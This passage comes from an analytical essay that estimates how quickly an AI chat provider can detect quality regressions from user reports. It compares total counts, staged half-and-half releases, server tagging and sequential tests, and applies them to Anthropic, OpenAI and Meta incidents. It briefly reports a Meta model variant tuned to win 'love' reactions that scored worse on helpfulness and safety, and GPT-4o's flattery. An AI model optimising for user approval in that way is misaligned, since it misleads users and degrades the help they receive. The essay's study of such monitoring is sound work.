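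A staged release works the same way. In the scenario, a random half of the users get the update and send 536 reports a day, while the other half send 500. The new version's share of reports is therefore 51.7% instead of 50%. If a viral post doubles the reports from both halves, the counts become 1,072 and 1,000, and the share is still 51.7%. Lindon and Malek prove that for Poisson counts, the chance that the next report comes from a given group doesn't depend on the overall reporting rate, provided that outside events multiply every group's reports by the same factor.

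If θ is the new version's actual share of reports and θ₀ is its share of users, the average evidence from one report is:

θ × ln(θ ÷ θ₀) + (1 − θ) × ln((1 − θ) ÷ (1 − θ₀))

With θ = 0.517 and θ₀ = 0.5, this is about 0.0006 per report. The two groups together send 1,036 reports a day, which supply 0.63 units of evidence. The delay therefore falls from 117 days to 5.90 ÷ 0.63, or about 9 days, without the provider collecting any more reports.

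Detection takes much longer, about 49 days, when the provider releases the update to 5% of users, because that group's share of reports rises only from 5% to 5.34%. But far fewer people have the faulty version in the meantime. It handles as many conversations as it would in 2.5 days of a full release, compared with 4.7 days for the half-and-half release. The small release is safer if the provider can wait, though few providers would hold back an update for seven weeks.

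A compromise is to release the update to 5% of users for a day or two and then to half. If the update doubles reports, the increase is detectable within a day even in the 5% group. The second stage is for detecting smaller regressions.

The nine-day figure assumes that the size of the rise is known in advance. Lindon and Malek's test estimates the size as reports arrive. In this scenario, it takes roughly 16 days if the starting assumption is that every possible split of reports is equally plausible, and roughly 12 days if it is a shift of about two percentage points.

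Random assignment also leaves some noise. A user who files five reports in a row adds them all to one group. If such clumping doubles the variance of the comparison, the delay doubles to about 19 days. The two groups must also have the same feedback button. Lindon and Malek recommend continuously checking that each group contains the intended share of users, because a bug in assignment or data processing can make two identical versions look different.

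### Netflix's experience with staged releases

Software companies already run such comparisons. Lindon and Malek describe a bug at a large streaming company that affected about 60% of devices. Their test detected it in less than a second, because videos were starting less often in the group with the new software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports two faults at Netflix that took about 65 and 11 seconds to detect. Netflix's previous tests would have needed 30 minutes or more.

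Netflix's tests are fast because every successful start sends a signal automatically, without anyone having to complain. If a bug prevented 60% of starts in one of two equal groups, a few dozen signals would be enough to detect it. An AI service with 1,000 reports a day collects that many reports in about an hour, so it could also detect a very large change quickly. Small changes take days to detect because each report provides little evidence of them.

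Lindon and colleagues also found that Netflix developers, hoping to catch problems early, repeatedly ran statistical tests meant to be run only once during a release. Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. With the usual 5% threshold, checking daily for 50 days would wrongly flag about a third of harmless updates. A sequential test accounts for repeated checks, so the provider can check after every report.

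### Using the release date

CUSUM treats every day as a possible start of a regression, so one false alarm a year requires ln(365), or 5.9, units of evidence. To check whether a particular update caused a regression, a provider can start a separate test on the release date. If it releases 12 updates a year and accepts one false alarm a year, each test can have a 1 in 12 chance of a false alarm and needs only ln(12), or 2.5, units.

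| Method | Unknown start date | Known start date, 12 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total count, variance 50 times the mean | 117 days | 49 days |
| Half-and-half release | 9 days | 4 days |

The advantage shrinks as releases become more frequent. With one release a week, detection takes about 6 days with the half-and-half release. A provider that changed something every day would gain no advantage from it.

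Without a comparison group, the known date is also less useful than the table suggests, because new releases attract complaints even when nothing is wrong. The provider still needs CUSUM for faults that appear later, such as the routing error, which spread after a load-balancing change that nobody would have tested as a model update.

### Recording which server answered

If each report records the type of server that produced the response, the provider can count reports from the affected servers separately. Those servers handle 0.8% of requests, so they normally account for 8 of the 1,000 daily reports, but during the fault they account for 80 a day.

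If reports are independent, one day supplies 80 × ln(10) − 72, or 112 units of evidence. A provider that searches 1,000 groups for a fault needs ln(365,000), or 12.8 units, instead of 5.9, and reaches that in about three hours. In the pessimistic case, a total of 1,000 reports has a standard deviation of 224, or 22%, which is fewer than two reports for a group with 8. Allowing for this variation halves the evidence to 57 units a day, but the alarm still comes on the first day.

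The recorded category has to match the fault fairly closely. If the category covers 8% of traffic and the fault affects only a tenth of that, reports in the category rise from 80 to 152 a day, and detection takes about three days. This is still much faster than detection with the half-and-half release, and engineers can see where to look.

### Which assumptions matter

Each row of the next table changes one assumption. The variance of the total count is 50 times the mean unless the row states otherwise. In the rows with more or fewer reports, ordinary swings stay at about 22% of the total.

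| Changed assumption | Total count | Half-and-half release | Affected servers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 days | 9 days | Under 1 day |
| Affected users 5 times as likely to report | 582 days | 47 days | Under 1 day |
| Affected users 20 times as likely to report | 27 days | 2 days | Under 1 day |
| 2% of requests affected | 19 days | 2 days | Under 1 day |
| One false alarm in ten years | 162 days | 13 days | Under 1 day |
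| Variance 10 times the mean | 23 days | 9 days | Under 1 day |
| 100 reports a day | 140 days | 94 days | About 1 day |
| 10,000 reports a day | 117 days | Under 1 day | Under 1 day |

The estimated detection times depend far more on the guess that affected users are ten times as likely to report than on the chosen false-alarm rate. If they are only five times as likely, detecting a regression in the half-and-half release takes more than six weeks.

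A service with ten times as many reports detects the fault ten times as fast if it gives the new model to half its users and compares their reports with those from the other half. The extra reports don't speed up detection if the service only watches its total, because normal fluctuations in the total grow in proportion to it.

### Replacing guesses with published rates

Published feedback rates give a rough idea of the size of the service in this scenario. At the dislike rate that Hong and colleagues found in a Chinese assistant, a service would need about 615,000 sessions a day to receive 1,000 reports. The Google developers studied by Nam and colleagues gave feedback more often, rating about 2% of conversations, but those ratings include praise. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about 0.1% of messages at Meta AI receive a "love"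 reaction.

Dissatisfaction in the text of conversations is much more common. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for it in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. About 9% contained at least one dissatisfied message. Affected users could be ten times as likely to express dissatisfaction only if nearly all of them did, so a factor of three seems more plausible.

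Dissatisfied messages can reveal a fault sooner than dislikes, even though they are a weaker signal. If 9% of the 615,000 sessions contained one, the provider would have about 56,000 signals a day. If a fault tripled the chance of such a message and affected 0.8% of requests, the daily count would rise by only 1.6%. With a half-and-half release, the provider would detect this rise in about 3 days, compared with 9 days using dislikes. Detecting it from the total count, which ordinarily swings by 22%, would take more than six years.

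In a live experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of a model, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Two versions, trained to earn love reactions, received 9.7% and 28% more of them than the third. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 reactions, so the smaller difference is about two standard errors and the larger one about six. With so few reactions, a 7.2% difference would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

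The version with 28% more love reactions also scored worse for helpfulness and safety in offline tests. If the company had judged a staged release only by what users liked, it would have chosen this version, making much the same mistake as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Han and colleagues also trained a model to predict love reactions. Across ten earlier versions, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in reactions from real users. A provider could try to predict complaints similarly and catch some regressions before anyone complains. This would work best for complaints about individual answers. Han and colleagues warn that slow outcomes, such as whether people keep using a product, are much harder to predict.

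### Overlapping changes, drift and late reports

Providers often make several changes at once. If one update raises complaints by 7% while another removes a bug that caused 7% of them, the total stays about the same. A provider can separate the two effects by giving each change to a separately chosen random half of users. A quarter of users then have both changes, a quarter have neither, and each comparison still uses all the reports. With ten changes at once, the stricter threshold needed to limit false alarms raises the detection delay from about 9 days to 13.

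Some changes do harm only in combination. Anthropic says the limit on response length hurt Claude Code's coding "in combination with other prompt changes". If a fault occurs only when two changes are both present, only half the users with either change will have the fault. Each comparison then shows half the effect, and detection takes about 37 days unless the provider also compares users who have both changes with everyone else.

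After that episode, Anthropic promised that any change that might make the model less intelligent would roll out gradually, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before it spreads further. Based on the calculation, a two-day soak would be long enough to detect a large regression but not one that adds 7% to complaints. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer. Volunteers may describe problems well, but they differ from other users, so their complaint rate can't be compared directly with everyone else's.

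A fault may also spread slowly. If the affected share of requests grows by 0.1 percentage points a day, an ideal detector takes about 12 days to find the fault with a half-and-half release and 28 days with the total count. By day 28, 2.8% of requests are going wrong. Real detectors with a moving baseline would do worse on the total count. A provider can keep a small group on the old version for longer as a comparison, but this doesn't help with a hardware fault that affects both versions.

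Xie points out that when a system's behaviour changes, a provider may need to suspend its old statistical guarantees and rebuild them. A service that needs 28 days to establish a baseline and changes its model every month would rarely have a valid baseline. Comparing two groups on the same day avoids most of this problem.

Unhappy users may also leave, so complaints could fall while a regression continues. In Nam and colleagues' data, developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to return in the next (correlation 0.15). At Meta, users whose share of thumbs-down ratings was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week.

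The calculated delays exclude the time users take to notice a fault and report it. If users need three days on average to realise that a coding tool has become worse, detection takes about three days longer. This matters most for the fastest methods, because users would take much longer to notice and report a fault than those methods would take to detect it from the reports.

### Small services and outside observers

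A company with 100 reports a day would need about three months to detect the fault with a half-and-half release, and one with ten would need two and a half years. Recording the server shortens the delay to about one day for the first company and perhaps two weeks for the second. Without that record, a small company would do better to run test questions every day than to wait for complaints.

Outside observers can have many complaints to analyse and still detect little. unitQ's *Chat GPT* (2026), a page from a company that analyses customer feedback, counts 171,305 reports about the ChatGPT app on Apple's and Google's app stores in the 30 days to November 9, 2026. That is about 5,700 a day, more than five times the number in the scenario. But an outsider can't divide the reports by the number of conversations, assign users to versions or see which server answered each user. If the total varies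 by 22% for ordinary reasons, a 7% rise takes about four months to detect, and even a 30% rise takes about a week.

The test that Dai and colleagues developed for over-represented groups similarly assumes that the administrator knows each group's share of all users. A regulator could ask the provider for those shares and for daily usage, which reveal much less than the conversations. Without these figures, it could compare complaints about one chatbot with complaints about its rivals over the same days. This would cancel the effect of news about AI in general, but not of news about one company.

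### Comparison with the recorded delays

The next table applies the same method to three of Anthropic's regressions, again with 1,000 reports a day. The rises in reports are guesses. For the length limit, the guess is that failures rose from 20% to 23% of tasks, based on a 3% drop on one evaluation, and that complaints rose in proportion. For the caching bug, the guess is that 3% of sessions were affected and that users in those sessions were ten times as likely as other users to report a problem.

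| Regression | What happened | Assumed rise in reports | Total count | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, first phase | About 3 weeks before the investigation | 7% | 117 days | Under 1 day, with the server recorded |
| Length limit | Fixed in 4 days | 15% | 28 days | 2 days, with a half-and-half release |
| Caching bug | Fixed in 15 days | 27% | 9 days | Under 1 day, with a half-and-half release |

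The routing error fits the pessimistic case better than the optimistic one, in which a detector could have raised an alarm around August 7. Anthropic's staff began investigating only around the time the fault spread, and a detector based on the total number of user reports would probably not have raised an alarm any earlier.

An alarm based on the server type could have come three weeks earlier, mostly helping by preventing the later spread. In the first 24 days, the error affected as many requests as a complete failure lasting about five hours. If it affected an average of 5% of requests over the next six days, it affected more requests in those six days than in the first 24.

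For the caching bug, the staged release might have sped up diagnosis more than detection, since staff were already investigating. A difference between users with and without the March 26 change would have pointed directly to the cause.

Counting complaints would have saved less time in the GPT-4o case. If complaints about flattery had doubled from 20 to 40 a day, a count of those complaints would have detected the rise in about two days, and OpenAI acted within three. Measuring flattery in the A/B test before launch would have saved more time.

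The same assumptions give a rough limit on what a provider could detect in about a week:

| What the provider has | Smallest change detected in about a week |
|---|---|
| Total count only | 30% rise in reports |
| Half-and-half release, 1,000 reports a day | 8% rise |
| Half-and-half release, 10,000 reports a day | 3% rise |
| Affected server type recorded, 1,000 reports a day | Fault in about 0.01% of requests |

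A provider can therefore readily detect sudden faults in a recorded part of the system and moderate declines that follow a staged update. It can detect a slight decline across the whole service only if it can compare versions and users notice the decline.

### Rare and severe harms

Counting reports fails when a harm is very rare. Suppose one conversation in a million ends with someone following dangerous medical advice, and an update doubles the rate. A service with 600,000 conversations a day would go from 0.6 cases a day to 1.2. If 2% of the people harmed report it, the provider would receive about one report every 6 weeks instead of one every 12. The best possible detector with one false alarm a year would take about three and a half years to detect the change, and by then the update would have harmed more than 700 people.

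Someone therefore has to read each such report as it arrives. If the harm is new, one credible report is enough to start an investigation. But at a reporting rate of 2%, the first report would come after about 50 people had been harmed. Making it easier for relatives, doctors and other witnesses to report would shorten that wait more than any improvement in statistical methods.

Some severe problems are common enough that a provider can count them by searching conversations instead of waiting for reports. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If the rate were one in 2,000, the service above would have 300 such conversations a day. If they were independent, the provider could detect a 20% rise in about a day, even if no users complained. This doesn't work for a harm that occurs once in a million conversations,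 because a classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000 would produce 600 false leads a day, or 1,000 for each real case.

There are far fewer reports to search. At two minutes each, 1,000 reports take 33 hours to read, about a day's work for four people. A service with 16,000 reports a day would need 67 people, so software would have to choose which reports people read first. If it passed on the 5% most likely to describe serious harm, four people could read those the same day.
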